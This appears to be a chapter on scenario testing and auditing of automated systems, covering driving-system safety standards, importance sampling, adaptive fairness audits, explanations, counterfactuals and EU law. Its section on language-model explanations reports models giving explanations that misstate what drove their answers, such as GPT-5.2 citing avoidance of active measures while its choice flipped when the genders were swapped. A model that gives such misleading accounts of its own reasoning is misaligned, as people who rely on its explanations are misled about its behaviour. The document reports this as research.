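Choosing values is harder for an automated driving system, because speeds and distances vary continuously. Op den Camp and de Gelder (2025), in *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems*, call the number of situations that such a system may meet "virtually infinite". Engineers therefore work with families of scenarios and specify them in stages.

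Testers begin with a description in words, such as "on a motorway, a car in the next lane cuts in ahead". They then give each quantity in the description a range, such as 60 to 130 km/h for the speed of the car under test and 5 to 60 metres for the gap. Finally, they pick one value from each range and run the resulting scenario. For example, the car under test is travelling at 100 km/h when another car doing 80 km/h pulls in 20 metres ahead. If neither changes speed, they collide in 3.6 seconds, or in 1.8 seconds if the gap is 10 metres. Five quantities with ten values each give 100,000 possible runs.

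The standard ISO 34502, *Road vehicles — Test scenarios for automated driving systems* (2022), sets out a process of this kind for motorways and similar roads. The tester defines what the tests must show and which situations are relevant, and then looks for risk factors, which are conditions that make harm more likely or more severe. A "critical scenario" includes at least one risk factor. The annexes divide critical scenarios into those that involve traffic, perception and control of the vehicle. A car cutting in would be a traffic problem, and low sun blinding a camera would be a perception problem. The tester also derives scenarios that cover the relevant situations, and an annex describes random testing to find critical scenarios that nobody has identified. The standard does not address misuse or cybersecurity.

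The ranges should reflect real traffic, which takes a lot of data. Organisations usually collect scenarios from one region or country and store them in their own formats. Op den Camp and de Gelder, who work at the Dutch research institute TNO, describe European projects that let testers search several of these databases through a single point of access. They also advise against testing only difficult situations. The risk from a system is roughly

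$$R = \sum_{s} \text{exposure}(s) \times P(\text{crash} \mid s) \times \text{severity}(s)$$

where exposure is how often situation $s$ occurs. A situation that arises every 10,000 km and causes a crash 1% of the time adds as many crashes as one that arises every 100 km and causes a crash 0.01% of the time. A tester who ran only the hard situation would miss half of these crashes.

Someone must also decide what counts as passing a scenario. Op den Camp and de Gelder take examples from a UN regulation on automated lane keeping. One clause sets a following distance, so each run either passes or fails. Another forbids collisions that are reasonably foreseeable and preventable, so judging a run requires an argument about what a competent human driver could have prevented. A third requires the system to aim for stable motion within its lane but gives no measure of stability.

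### The UN rules of 2026

In June 2026 a UN forum on vehicle standards approved the first global rules for fully automated driving. According to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026), a system must drive at least as well as a competent human, and manufacturers must demonstrate its safety through simulation, track tests and trials on real roads. The simulation tools must meet credibility criteria, because a system that brakes in time for a simulated pedestrian may not brake in time for a real one.

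The rules have two legal forms because countries voted on the same text under two agreements, one from 1958 and one from 1998 (CTV News, *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*). Members of the 1958 agreement accept each other's approvals. The United States, Canada and China belong only to the 1998 agreement, which has no mutual recognition. The 1958 version, UN Regulation No. 185, cannot take effect before the end of January 2027. A United Nations treaty notice dated 30 July 2026 gives members six months to object, and the regulation fails if more than a fifth of them do.

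GlobalAutoRegs reports that, according to the co-chair of the group that drafted the new rules, they rely more on the manufacturer's safety management, its documented argument that the system is safe, and monitoring on the road than on strict test methods with pass/fail criteria. That seems sensible because no list of scenarios could cover everything, but it leaves the manufacturer a lot of influence over which scenarios its system faces. An authority then has to judge whether the manufacturer chose well. A short compulsory list can limit this discretion. The French transport ministry's DGITM (2025) describes about ten "essential" scenarios, mostly with specified values, that every system should face.

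### Making rare dangers frequent

A simulation that copies ordinary traffic spends nearly all its time on uneventful driving. In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (Nature, 2023), Shuo Feng, Henry Liu and colleagues made dangerous moments more frequent by training the simulated drivers around the car under test to make hostile manoeuvres when these were likely to matter. They trained these drivers only on the moments relevant to safety. They then ran a real automated car on test tracks, surrounded by simulated traffic, and reported that the evaluation ran between 1,000 and 100,000 times faster.

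Counting the crashes in such a simulation would make any car look terrible, so each crash has to count for less. The correction, which statisticians call importance sampling, is

$$\hat{p} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} c_i\,\frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}$$

Here $c_i$ is 1 if encounter $i$ ends in a crash and 0 otherwise, $p(x_i)$ is how likely the encounter is in ordinary traffic, and $q(x_i)$ is how likely it is in the altered simulation.

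Suppose that one encounter in 10,000 is a sharp cut-in, and that a car crashes in 5% of those and never otherwise. An ordinary simulation would then produce about five crashes per million encounters. If the tester makes half of the encounters sharp cut-ins, 2,000 encounters produce about 50 crashes. To correct for the extra cut-ins, the tester counts each crash as $0.0001/0.5 = 0.0002$ of a crash. The estimated crash rate is then $50 \times 0.0002 / 2{,}000$, which is again five per million.

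The same correction could make other scenario tests more informative. Tests on deliberately chosen applicants normally cannot show how often a lender's system errs in practice. But an auditor can estimate the real error rate by weighting the results, if the applicants were picked at random with known probabilities and the auditor knows how common each kind is among real applicants.

The estimate depends on those frequencies being right. If sharp cut-ins are twice as common as assumed, the true crash rate is twice the estimate. The correction also misses any danger that the simulation never generates, such as a mattress falling off a lorry.

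### Letting each answer choose the next query

The loan tester needed cases near the threshold but did not know where it was. A tester can find it with a few queries. Suppose the system refuses an applicant from area A with a permanent contract and seven years at the address when his income is €20,000, but approves him at €80,000. The tester tries €50,000, which is approved, then €35,000, which is refused, and keeps halving the gap. After six queries, the tester knows the lowest approved income to the nearest thousand, €46,000. Another six show that someone from area B with a temporary contract needs €56,000.

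Doing this for all four combinations of area and contract takes 24 queries. Applicants in three of the combinations need an income of €46,000, and only those in the fourth need more, so the tester has found the penalty and its size from approvals and refusals alone. The method assumes that a higher income never hurts an applicant, which is true of this system but would need checking in another. The tester also had to think of comparing areas and contracts.

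Hartmann and colleagues apply a similar idea to language models. Their method, BAFA (short for Bounded Active Fairness Auditor), estimates how much better a system works for one group than for another. In one of their experiments the system scores online comments for toxicity. For each group, they measure the chance that a toxic comment gets a higher score than a harmless one, a quantity known as the AUC. The gap is

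$$\Delta_{\text{AUC}} = \text{AUC}_{g=0} - \text{AUC}_{g=1}$$

where $g$ marks the group. BAFA works in rounds:

1. Submit a small starting sample that includes both groups.
2. Train two small models to reproduce the system's scores so far. Push one towards the largest gap that still fits those scores, and the other towards the smallest.
3. Treat the two gaps as the upper and lower limits, and their midpoint as the estimate.
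4. Submit the texts on which the two models disagree most, since the system's answers to these should narrow the range fastest.
5. Repeat until the range is narrow enough.

Hartmann and colleagues compared this with stratified sampling, which draws texts at random from each group. They audited a toxicity classifier that they had deliberately biased, with a gap of about 0.14. They also audited GPT-4.1-mini, a commercial language model, on guessing people's professions from short biographies. There the gap between men and women was between about 0.02 and 0.045. These are the queries each method needed before its average error fell below a target:

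| Audit | Target error | BAFA | Stratified sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comments | 0.05 | 80 | 452 |
| Comments | 0.02 | 144 | 5,956 |
| Biographies | 0.05 | 148 | 212 |
| Biographies | 0.02 | 340 | 1,748 |

The largest saving, a factor of 41, comes from the artificially biased classifier. It is imprecise because the figure of 5,956 has a 95% interval from 1,268 to 7,652. The factor of five on biographies is probably a better guide to commercial systems. At the looser target, the saving on biographies is small, and the result would not be much use because an error of 0.05 is bigger than the gap. BAFA also did worse than simple sampling on the biographies for the first 100 to 120 queries.

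A real auditor would also have only BAFA's range to go by, whereas Hartmann and colleagues knew the true gap and could see when the error became small. On the comments, the range contained the true gap at least 95% of the time. On the biographies it did so less often, probably because the small models were too unlike the system they were copying.

BAFA uses fewer queries but a lot of computing power, and Hartmann and colleagues admit that this conflicts with their aim of helping auditors with little money. It also needs texts with known right answers and scores from the system being tested, and the loan system provides neither.

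### Stopping when the evidence looks strong

An auditor who picks cases as she goes will probably also decide as she goes when to stop, which can produce false alarms. A standard statistical test wrongly reports a problem 5% of the time if she checks the result once, after a number of cases fixed in advance. If she checks at five evenly spaced points and stops at the first "significant" result, the rate is about 14%, and with ten checks it is about 19%. Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees*, note that someone who keeps checking indefinitely is certain to get a false alarm. This can happen to an honest auditor, because it is natural to stop once the evidence looks convincing.

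Zhou and colleagues replace the usual test with a bet. Suppose that a system ought to be right at least 80% of the time in every sizeable group of cases, and the auditor suspects that it manages only 60% in one group. She starts with a stake of 1 and draws random cases from that group. Each right answer multiplies her stake by $0.6/0.8 = 0.75$, and each wrong answer multiplies it by $0.4/0.2 = 2$. If the system really is right 80% of the time, the average multiplier is

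$$0.8 \times 0.75 + 0.2 \times 2 = 1$$

so she cannot expect to gain. If it is right more often, she should expect to lose. This remains true if she switches to another group halfway through, or stops whenever she likes. A theorem called Ville's inequality then guarantees that the chance of her stake ever reaching 20 is at most 1 in 20.

If six of her first ten cases come back wrong, her stake is $2^6 \times 0.75^4 \approx 20.3$. She can stop there and report a failure, and the risk of a false alarm is still no more than 5%. The running stake is an example of an e-process, and a guarantee that holds at every stopping point is called anytime-valid.

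The auditor may choose which group to bet against but must draw cases from it at random, so she can't pick ten applicants she already knows the system gets wrong. The group must also make up a minimum share of all cases, which was 5% in the experiments.

Zhou and colleagues test for failure by betting against the claim that no sizeable group falls below the standard. To test for a pass, they run a second bet against the claim that this auditor's way of searching will find such a failing group within a set number of cases. Winning the second bet means that the system has passed this audit. A valid method can declare a failure at any time, but they prove that none can usefully declare a pass before the set number of cases is up. An auditor with limited money can therefore stop early only if the system fails.

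A pass is weak evidence if the auditor searched poorly for faults. In one experiment, Zhou and colleagues simulated a system that did badly on chemistry questions. Auditors who sampled evenly across subjects, or who fixed their strategy beforehand, often passed it. An adaptive auditor, which used each result to predict where the next errors would be, found the fault more often. An auditor told exactly where the fault lay needed only about 15 to 25 cases.

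Zhou and colleagues also tested a language model that extracts facts such as housing problems from medical notes. It agreed with human readers 88% of the time overall, but between 58% and 100% of the time depending on the category. The standard was 83%, so the average met it while some categories fell far below it. The adaptive auditor concentrated on the weak categories and needed fewer notes than any other auditor except one that was given the weak categories in advance. Their auditor was a program, but a person or an AI agent could choose the groups instead.

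### Cost, blind spots and access

| Method | Cost | What it misses | Who can use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known hazards | Few runs, but time spent on records and interviews | Harms that nobody has noticed or reported | Anyone who can submit a case |
| Combination coverage | Often a few dozen runs or fewer, with free tools | Larger interactions, untested values, effects far from the threshold | Anyone who can submit invented cases |
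| Scenario families | Thousands of runs, a simulator and traffic data | Situations outside the descriptions, errors in the simulator | Mostly manufacturers and well-funded test bodies |
| Adaptive choice | Fewer runs, but often more computing and statistical skill | Whatever the measure or search strategy overlooks | Auditors with repeated access and, for BAFA and the bets, a way to mark answers right or wrong |

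An operator who can re-enter a case with changed details could use the first two methods, and even the halving search. Applicants usually can't use any of them, but they can supply the complaints an auditor starts from.

The methods work better together because each can supply something another lacks. An auditor of the loan system might take area and contract from the complaint, use the halving search to find an income near the threshold, and then vary the remaining facts with a covering array around that income. Zhou and colleagues also recommend combining expert knowledge with a data-driven search, since experts help most when there are few results to learn from, and the search can eventually find scenarios they did not consider.

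If the lender will only run a fixed list of cases for the auditor, the auditor can still draw up that list using known hazards, covering arrays and scenario families. The auditor cannot choose cases adaptively, because that requires seeing each answer, or at least each batch of answers, before choosing what to submit next.

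## What users learn from trying alternative cases

An auditor with repeated access can run hundreds of queries, but most users can run only a handful, if any. What users want to learn from these queries depends on their role. An operator wants to predict what the system will do with the next file so that she can tell which outputs to check, while a person affected by a decision wants to know what would have changed it.

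Researchers measure how well people understand a system by asking them to predict its outputs, and they call a system simulatable if people can do this. In forward simulation, a person sees a new case and predicts the output. In counterfactual simulation, the person sees a case and the system's output for it, then predicts the output for an altered version of that case.

For example, suppose a clerk at the lender knows that the loan system refused the first applicant, and has read the letter giving insufficient income as the reason. The clerk then tries to predict what the system would have decided if she had had a permanent contract. Because her income would be the same, the clerk predicts another refusal, but the system would have approved her. The prediction is wrong because the letter is true but incomplete.

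### Do explanations help people predict?

Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, ran some of the first experiments to isolate how explanations affect people's ability to predict a model's outputs. They asked 32 undergraduates to predict the outputs of two small neural networks. One labelled film reviews as positive or negative, and the other predicted from personal records whether someone earned more than $50,000. Each student made a round of predictions without explanations and then repeated it with them. Hase and Bansal chose cases on which the networks were wrong as often as right, so that students could not score well by giving the correct answer and ignoring the network.

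The study compared five kinds of explanation. LIME, which lists the facts that counted for and against an output, raised accuracy on the income records by 11 percentage points, from an average of about 71%. Prototype explanations, which show a similar known case, raised accuracy in counterfactual simulation by nearly 10 points, from about 63%. No other result was statistically significant. Twenty comparisons would be expected to produce about one significant result by chance alone, so these two are encouraging but not conclusive.

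One of the five methods came close to letting people see variants by showing a series of small edits that eventually changed the network's output. Accuracy in counterfactual simulation was 2.5 points higher with this method, give or take about 12, which is too imprecise to show whether it helps.

In one film review test, the network rated "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events" as positive, and students had to predict its rating after several words were changed. One explanation method, Anchor, gave the word "bittersweet" as a sufficient condition for the positive rating. In the altered review, "teary" replaced "bittersweet", so the explanation no longer applied, and the network now rated the review negative. Only 7 of the 13 answers students gave after seeing an explanation of any kind were correct.

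The students also rated each explanation from 1 to 7 for how well it showed why the network had produced its output. The ratings did not predict whether a student would get the next answer right. On the film reviews, a rating of 5 instead of 4 was associated with a change in accuracy of between −2.9 and +5.2 points. Hase and Bansal note that this does not show there is no link. Still, an organisation learns little about whether its staff understand a system by asking whether they like its explanations.

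### Explanations that language models write

Language models can explain their own answers in fluent prose, though *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) casts doubt on whether this reflects genuine introspection. The explanations might still help people predict the model's answers. In *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023) describe GPT-4 saying that a bacon sandwich would be hard to find in Casablanca because people in Muslim-majority countries rarely eat pork. A reader would expect it to say the same of pork belly, but GPT-4 said that pork belly is not hard to find there. Across many such questions, people's inferences from the explanations matched the model's yes-or-no answers about 80% of the time, and the match was no better when the explanations were convincing.

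*Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, January 2026) tested whether people predict a model's answers better with its explanations than without them. Twenty-eight student volunteers saw a general-knowledge question with GPT-4's yes-or-no answer and predicted its answer to an altered question. They then did the same with GPT-4's explanation in front of them. Accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, while average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5.

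Hong and Roth report that explanations gave people a gain of two points, without a significance test. That is too little to support their conclusion that explanations consistently help people as well as models. People's confidence rose much more, which is worrying if operators react the same way, because a confident operator has less reason to check. One volunteer predicted that GPT-4 would judge police work dangerous because its explanation had compared mail carriers with more dangerous jobs. Hong and Roth use this example to show how a plausible detail can distract people from what determines the answer.

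Two language models also made the predictions. The average gains were about 30 percentage points for the weaker model and 15 for the stronger one, but these figures overstate the benefit of the explanations because the models could decline to guess, which counted as a wrong answer, whereas the volunteers had to choose. In one typical comparison, an explanation raised the weaker model's overall accuracy from 48% to 81%, mostly by making it guess more often. Its accuracy on the questions it attempted rose only from 84% to 88%. On the questions that people had also answered, the model judge agreed with them only about 60% of the time, which is low for yes-or-no answers and a reason not to treat results from model judges as results about people.

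The largest of these studies had no human participants either. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, collected 7,000 pairs of cases on subjects such as heart disease, income and moral dilemmas. The cases in a pair usually differed in no more than two facts. Eighteen language models decided the cases and explained their decisions, and five models tried to predict the second decision from the first. Mayne and colleagues measured the improvement as a share of what was possible:

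$$\text{NSG} = \frac{\text{Acc}_{\text{with}} - \text{Acc}_{\text{without}}}{1 - \text{Acc}_{\text{without}}}$$

Normalized simulatability gain (NSG) is the share of prediction errors that explanations remove. If explanations raise accuracy from 80% to 85%, they remove a quarter of the errors, so the NSG is 25%. The actual gains were between 3.8 and 10.8 percentage points, or an NSG of 11% to 37%. A model's own explanations helped predictors more than those written by another model that had given the same answer, which suggests that a model's explanations contain some information specific to that model.

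But between 5% and 15% of the explanations led all five predictors to the wrong answer. GPT-5.2, for instance, had to choose between letting a car kill four men and swerving into four women. It stayed on course and explained that it would avoid taking active measures. When the men and women swapped places, it swerved. An operator could have discovered this by running the swapped case, but not by reading the first explanation alone.

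Hong and Roth returned to the question in June 2026 with *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, which compares explanations that models write with feature attributions, which identify the parts of the input that most influenced the output. The attribution method they used finds these parts by altering the input and observing how the output changes, so it is a kind of automated scenario test. Three small language models answered questions about short passages, and GPT-5-mini predicted their answers to a different question about the same passage.

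| What GPT-5-mini saw | Gain in exactly correct predictions (points) |
|---|---|
| Reasoning written before the answer | 18.4 to 24.0 |
| Most influential sentence | 9.9 to 16.9 |
| Most influential sentence and words | 8.1 to 8.9 |
| Justification written after the answer | 2.8 to 4.5 |
| Influential parts, rewritten in fluent prose | 1.7 to 2.4 |
| Most influential words alone | −1.1 to 0.6 |

The reasoning did best, but much of its value seems to come from the information it contains about the passage. When GPT-5-mini read Llama's reasoning and predicted the other two models' answers, the average gain was still 18.2 points, compared with 24.0 for Llama's own answers. The fluent rewrite made the attributions more readable but removed most of their benefit, which is a useful warning for anyone designing explanations.

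### Rules or weights

Human participants did much better in a study of simpler explanations. In *Rules or Weights?*, Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026) recruited 340 people online to predict how a small neural network would classify wines or mushrooms from six measurements. Some participants saw weights, which show how much each measurement adds or subtracts. Others saw rules as a flowchart with thresholds, and a third group saw a mixture. Both kinds of explanation approximated the network and agreed with it on 90% of the cases.

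In forward simulation, where guessing would give 50%, the rules group got 78.7% of the mushrooms right with the flowchart in view and 63.9% with it hidden. For wine, the figures were 74.8% and 63.9%. Hiding the weights made no significant difference to the weights group, probably because it is easier to remember that alcohol counts in a wine's favour than to remember a flowchart. With explanations hidden, the weights group did better than the rules group on wine (72.3% against 63.9%), but with explanations in view it did worse on mushrooms (65.6% against 78.7%), so neither format is best for every system. A flowchart could easily show the loan system's combined penalty, which would be awkward to show as weights because area B and a temporary contract count only together.

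Rawshan and colleagues also set a harder task, which they too call counterfactual simulation. Participants had to change one measurement to change the network's output. On the wine data, they succeeded in 43.6% of attempts after learning weights and 26.8% after learning rules. The researchers' cognitive model suggests that many participants repeated a change they had made earlier, whether or not it suited the new case. Another 300 people could not take part because they had failed a short comprehension test, so the participants were a selected group.

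None of these experiments let people choose cases to submit and see the results, so they give only indirect evidence about whether trying variants helps operators predict the system's decisions. A trial shows what the system does with that particular case, which an explanation cannot guarantee. Operators who are allowed to re-enter cases could test how well they understand the system by writing down a prediction before each run and counting how many were right.

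### Four true explanations for one refusal

A refused applicant also needs to know what change would reverse the decision, without having to guess. In *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017), Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell proposed that the organisation making the decision should find such a change and tell the applicant. This is a counterfactual explanation, which states a change to the input that would have led to a different decision. It is a matched pair built in reverse, since the tester starts from the wanted decision and searches for the change. They argued that it could help people understand a decision, contest it, or do better next time, without requiring the organisation to disclose its model.

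For the first applicant, with €50,000, seven years at her address in area B and a temporary contract, four single changes would have been enough:

| Change | New score | Can she act on it? |
|---|---|---|
| Living in area A | 64 | Not by moving, which resets her years at the address |
| A permanent contract | 64 | Only if an employer offers her one |
| An income of €56,000 | 60 | Perhaps, with a 12% rise |
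| Ten years at the address | 60 | By waiting three years, if nothing else changes |

All four statements are true, but a true counterfactual explanation can still be bad advice. The first statement compares her with an otherwise identical person who has lived in area A for seven years. If she moved there herself, she would gain ten points and lose 14, leaving her with 50. She would then have to wait five years for approval, two years longer than if she had stayed put.

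The explanation about the applicant's area is the best of the four for contesting the refusal, particularly if the lender's policy forbids decisions based on where people live. The explanations about income and years at the address are more practical for someone who only wants a loan. A lender that gives only one explanation can choose the one about income, which is true and helpful, and never mention the area.

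The choice need not be deliberate. Wachter and colleagues suggested searching for the smallest change that produces the wanted output:

$$\arg\min_{x'}\max_{\lambda}\;\lambda\,\bigl(f(x')-y'\bigr)^2 + d(x,x')$$

Here $x$ is the original case, $x'$ the altered one, $f$ the system's score and $y'$ the wanted score. The first term penalises missing the wanted score, $\lambda$ sets how heavily, and $d$ measures the size of the change. To compare euros with years, $d$ divides each change by how much that fact typically varies between people. If income typically varies by €12,000 and time at the address by three years, a rise of €6,000 counts as 0.5 and three more years count as 1. The income change is smaller, so the applicant is told about income. If time at the address typically varies by ten years, those three years count as only 0.3, and she is told about time at the address instead.

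Area is harder to handle because the suggested measure of variation, the median absolute deviation, is zero for a yes-or-no fact whenever most applicants have the same answer. Somebody then has to decide by hand how large a change living somewhere else counts as, and that choice determines whether area ever appears in an explanation.

Listing every change that would work on its own would solve the problem for the first applicant but not for everyone. Suppose a second applicant is identical except that she earns €45,000 and scores 49. Changing only her area to A, or only her contract to permanent, raises her score to 59, which is still a refusal. Her list would therefore contain only income and years at the address, even though the area penalty raises the income she needs by €10,000. To reveal the penalty, the lender would have to tell her the income she would need in each area.

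### What European law requires

An Austrian court ruled that Dun & Bradstreet had broken data protection law by failing to give the Austrian phone customer "meaningful information about the logic involved". She still did not get an explanation, and the court responsible for enforcing the ruling had to ask the Court of Justice of the European Union what the company should do (case C-203/22).

The Court accepted counterfactual information as one possible answer but did not require it, and its press release gives no rule for choosing which change to mention. The company's general duty to explain how it used her data may protect her better, because a letter that mentioned only income would probably breach that duty if the system also used her area. The judgment, as quoted by datenschutz-notizen, requires the explanation to be in a "concise, transparent, intelligible and easily accessible form".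 The Court also ruled out national laws that generally deny access whenever it would compromise a trade secret.

These rights apply to automated decisions, which leaves a gap where a person makes the final decision with a system's help. Article 86 of the EU's AI Act addresses this gap for certain high-risk systems, including those used for credit scoring, hiring and public benefits. If a decision based on such a system's output significantly affects someone in a way that she considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights, she can ask the organisation that used the system for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The article does not mention changed data.

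Under the Act as adopted in 2024, Article 86 was to apply from 2 August 2026. The National Law Review reported that an amending law in July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028. Article 86 is in a different chapter from most of those duties but depends on the same high-risk category, so an applicant may have trouble relying on it before the later dates.

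### Audits by ordinary users

People who get no useful explanation can sometimes investigate together. In September 2020, Twitter users suspected that the site's software for cropping photo previews favored white faces. They posted tall images with the white politician Mitch McConnell at one end and Barack Obama at the other, then swapped the two. The preview showed McConnell both times. Swapping the positions ruled out the possibility that the software was simply cropping to the top or bottom of the picture.

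Twitter's own analysis, published in May 2021, found a 4% difference from equal treatment in favour of white people. Users had been right about the direction of the bias, but the most widely shared pictures suggested a much stronger effect. The analysis also found an 8% difference in favour of women, which the best-known tests could not have shown because they compared two men. Twitter later offered prizes for finding more biases, and the winning entry showed that the software also favoured faces edited to look younger and slimmer.

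The Apple Card complaints show how comparing cases can mislead users when they can't control the inputs. In November 2019 the software developer David Heinemeier Hansson complained that his credit limit was 20 times his wife's, although they filed joint tax returns. Other couples reported similar gaps. New York's Department of Financial Services examined data on nearly 400,000 applicants and reported in March 2021 that it had found no unlawful discrimination against women. Spouses who share their finances can still have different incomes, debts and credit histories, so they are not a matched pair. But the complaints did expose how poorly the bank had explained its decisions to customers, which the department criticised.

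### Why most applicants can test very little

A loan applicant cannot keep submitting invented versions of herself the way anyone could keep posting pictures on Twitter. Giving false information on a real application may be fraud, and in many credit systems each application leaves a record that can count against her. The halving search took 24 queries to find the loan system's penalty. An applicant who can try again only when her circumstances change may get one query a year, and the lender may retrain the model between queries.

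With so few tries, people tend to test what they already suspect. In a 1960 experiment, the psychologist Peter Wason told people that the numbers 2, 4, 6 obeyed a rule, and let them propose other triples to discover it. Many proposed only triples that fitted their first guess, such as numbers rising by two, and so never found out that any rising numbers would do. The first applicant could make the same mistake. After reading the lender's letter, she asks a clerk to try her application with incomes of €52,000, €54,000 and €56,000. The third succeeds, and she concludes that income was the reason. She would have learned more by trying a different area once, but the letter gave her no reason to do so.

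Many systems allow no trial queries. Some lenders offer an online eligibility checker, where an applicant can change her details freely without formally applying. This is the closest most people get to black-box access, but it helps only if the checker uses the same model and collects the same information as the real application, and the applicant cannot confirm either.

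## What a clean test result proves

Suppose an auditor who can query a lender's system freely draws 3,000 applications at random from those the lender receives, changes each applicant's address to a different area, and finds that no decision changes. She can't conclude that the address never matters, because her sample could have missed a rare effect, but she can calculate an upper limit on how common such an effect is likely to be.

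### The rule of three

Let $p$ be the share of applications that would fail the test. One random application passes with probability $1-p$, so $n$ of them all pass with probability $(1-p)^n$. The highest failure rate that a clean run leaves plausible, by the usual 95% standard, is the one at which this probability falls to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad n\ln(1-p) = \ln 0.05 \approx -3 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

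The last step uses the approximation $\ln(1-p) \approx -p$, which holds when $p$ is small. With 3,000 clean runs, the auditor can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 0.1%. That is, if the true rate were 0.1% or more, she would see 3,000 clean runs in a row at most 5% of the time. This doesn't mean the system has a 95% chance of being that good, because that chance also depends on what she knew beforehand.

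Statisticians call this the rule of three. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, a reminder aimed particularly at surgeons, takes it from a 1983 paper by Hanley. If a surgeon's first 30 patients have no complications, the true complication rate could still be as high as 10%. The upper limit rises to about $4.7/n$ after one failure in $n$ runs and about $6.3/n$ after two.

According to O'Reilly's *Case Summary*, a textbook extract, the rule applies only when the runs are independent, have only two possible outcomes, and all have the same probability of failure. Scenario tests often break the first condition. If the auditor writes 3,000 application letters from 30 templates, and the system treats all the letters from one template alike, she has in effect run only 30 tests, and her upper limit on the failure rate is about 10% rather than 0.1%.

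The limit is also a poor estimate of the failure rate. Winkler, Smith and Fryback warn in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* that using it as one in later calculations, to be cautious, can backfire. Suppose the lender must choose between the new system and an old one that fails in 0.05% of cases. If it uses the 0.1% limit as its estimate for the new system, it will keep the old one. But if it starts by treating every failure rate as equally likely and then takes account of the 3,000 clean runs, its estimate is only 0.033%. Another common neutral starting point gives about half that. Winkler and colleagues recommend starting from what is already known, such as how often similar systems fail, rather than from a neutral assumption.

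### 275 million miles without a death

Under the rule of three, showing that a failure is very rare takes a very large number of tests without one. *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) estimates how far self-driving cars would have to travel to show that they kill no more people per mile than human drivers do. The United States had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles driven in 2013. Dividing three by that rate gives 275 million miles, which the cars would have to drive without a death. A hundred cars averaging 25 miles per hour, day and night, would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

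The distance depends on how much confidence is required. At 50% confidence, which the car industry sometimes uses for components, the same calculation gives about 64 million miles, and at 99%, about 420 million. The distance depends even more on how common the harm is. Human drivers cause about 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, so just under four million miles without an injury would be enough at 95% confidence.

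Even a good car would often fail this test. A car as safe as a human driver would cause about three deaths on average in 275 million miles, and would have a clean record only 5% of the time. A car twice as safe would have one about 22% of the time. Kalra and Paddock also calculated how many miles it would take to estimate a death rate to within 20%, if the rate were about the same as for human drivers. The cars would have to drive 8.8 billion miles, which would take the same fleet 400 years, and they would be expected to kill about 96 people. Accelerated simulation can reduce the time if the simulated traffic is realistic enough.

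Waymo's cars passed a million miles on public roads with nobody behind the wheel in January 2023, according to Waymo's *First Million Rider-Only Miles* (2023). In *Safety performance of the Waymo rider-only automated driving system*, Victor, Kusano and colleagues found no reported injuries in those miles. This was good evidence that the cars weren't very dangerous, but it couldn't show that they were safer than human drivers. By the rule of three, the injury rate could still have been as high as 300 per 100 million miles, nearly four times the national figure for human drivers. The comparison is rough because Waymo's cars drove only in parts of California and Arizona, and this early company figure is weak evidence about Waymo's record today.

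### Who has to prove what

Kalra and Paddock assume that the car is no safer than a human driver and ask what would overturn that assumption. They could instead have assumed that it is safe. Cen and Alur (2024) argue in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* that every audit involves this kind of choice, because an audit is a hypothesis test.

They define a function $g$ that measures how far a system $f$ exceeds the permitted limit, so the system complies if $g(f) \le 0$. If the standard allows failures in 1% of cases, $g(f)$ is the failure rate minus 0.01. The auditor adopts one of two presumptions and abandons it only if the evidence against it is strong:

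$$\text{presume compliance: } g(f) \le 0 \qquad\qquad \text{presume non-compliance: } g(f) > 0$$

The same evidence can give opposite verdicts. Here the auditor requires 95% confidence before giving up either presumption.

| Evidence | Verdict if she presumes compliance | Verdict if she presumes non-compliance |
|---|---|---|
| 100 cases, no failures | complies | does not comply |
| 100 cases, 3 failures | complies | does not comply |
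| 100 cases, 4 failures | does not comply | does not comply |
| 300 cases, no failures | complies | complies |

Under a standard that permits a 1% failure rate, three failures in 100 cases aren't enough to overturn a presumption of compliance, because a system that just met the standard would fail at least three times in about 8% of such tests. If the system is instead presumed noncompliant, 100 cases without a failure aren't enough to clear it, since by the rule of three its failure rate could still be as high as 3%.

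Whether the auditor presumes compliance or non-compliance also affects how many cases the system's owner will want to supply. Suppose a lender's system fails in 3% of cases. If the auditor presumes compliance, she will catch it only about 35% of the time with 100 cases, but almost certainly with 1,000, so the lender has a good reason to supply as few as it can. If she presumes non-compliance, an owner with a good system will want to supply plenty of cases, because it will fail the audit without them.

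The rules for Local Law 144, New York City's law on automated hiring tools, ask for enough past data to make the bias audit "statistically significant" but don't say what the auditor should presume about the tool. Cen and Alur point out that a result can be significant only against a presumption. If the auditor presumes that a tool is unbiased, and it is, more data will produce a significant result only by false alarm. The rules also don't say how far back the employer's data must go, so if the auditor presumes compliance, an employer benefits from releasing little data.

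Cen and Alur think the right presumption depends on context. Presuming non-compliance seems fair when the owner controls the evidence and can easily produce more of it, as a lender can by running a few thousand applications overnight. This presumption is much harsher when failures are very rare and each test is slow. If safety were judged by deaths alone, Kalra and Paddock's presumption would keep every self-driving car off the road for years, including ones that would save lives.

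Both verdicts also depend on an assumption about where the cases come from. Cen and Alur note that an auditor can't define her chance of a false alarm without such an assumption. The cases discussed so far come from the conditions in which people will use the system.

### Failures that are rare in testing and common in use

Suppose instead that a lender tests the invented loan system on applications from a city where hardly anyone in area B has a temporary contract. Only 1 in 10,000 of these applicants loses a loan because of the combined penalty. The lender then opens a branch in area B, beside a warehouse that hires temporary staff, and 20% of applicants there lose their loans because of it. The failure rates of 0.01% in testing and 20% in use are both correct, because the system is the same but the applicants are different.

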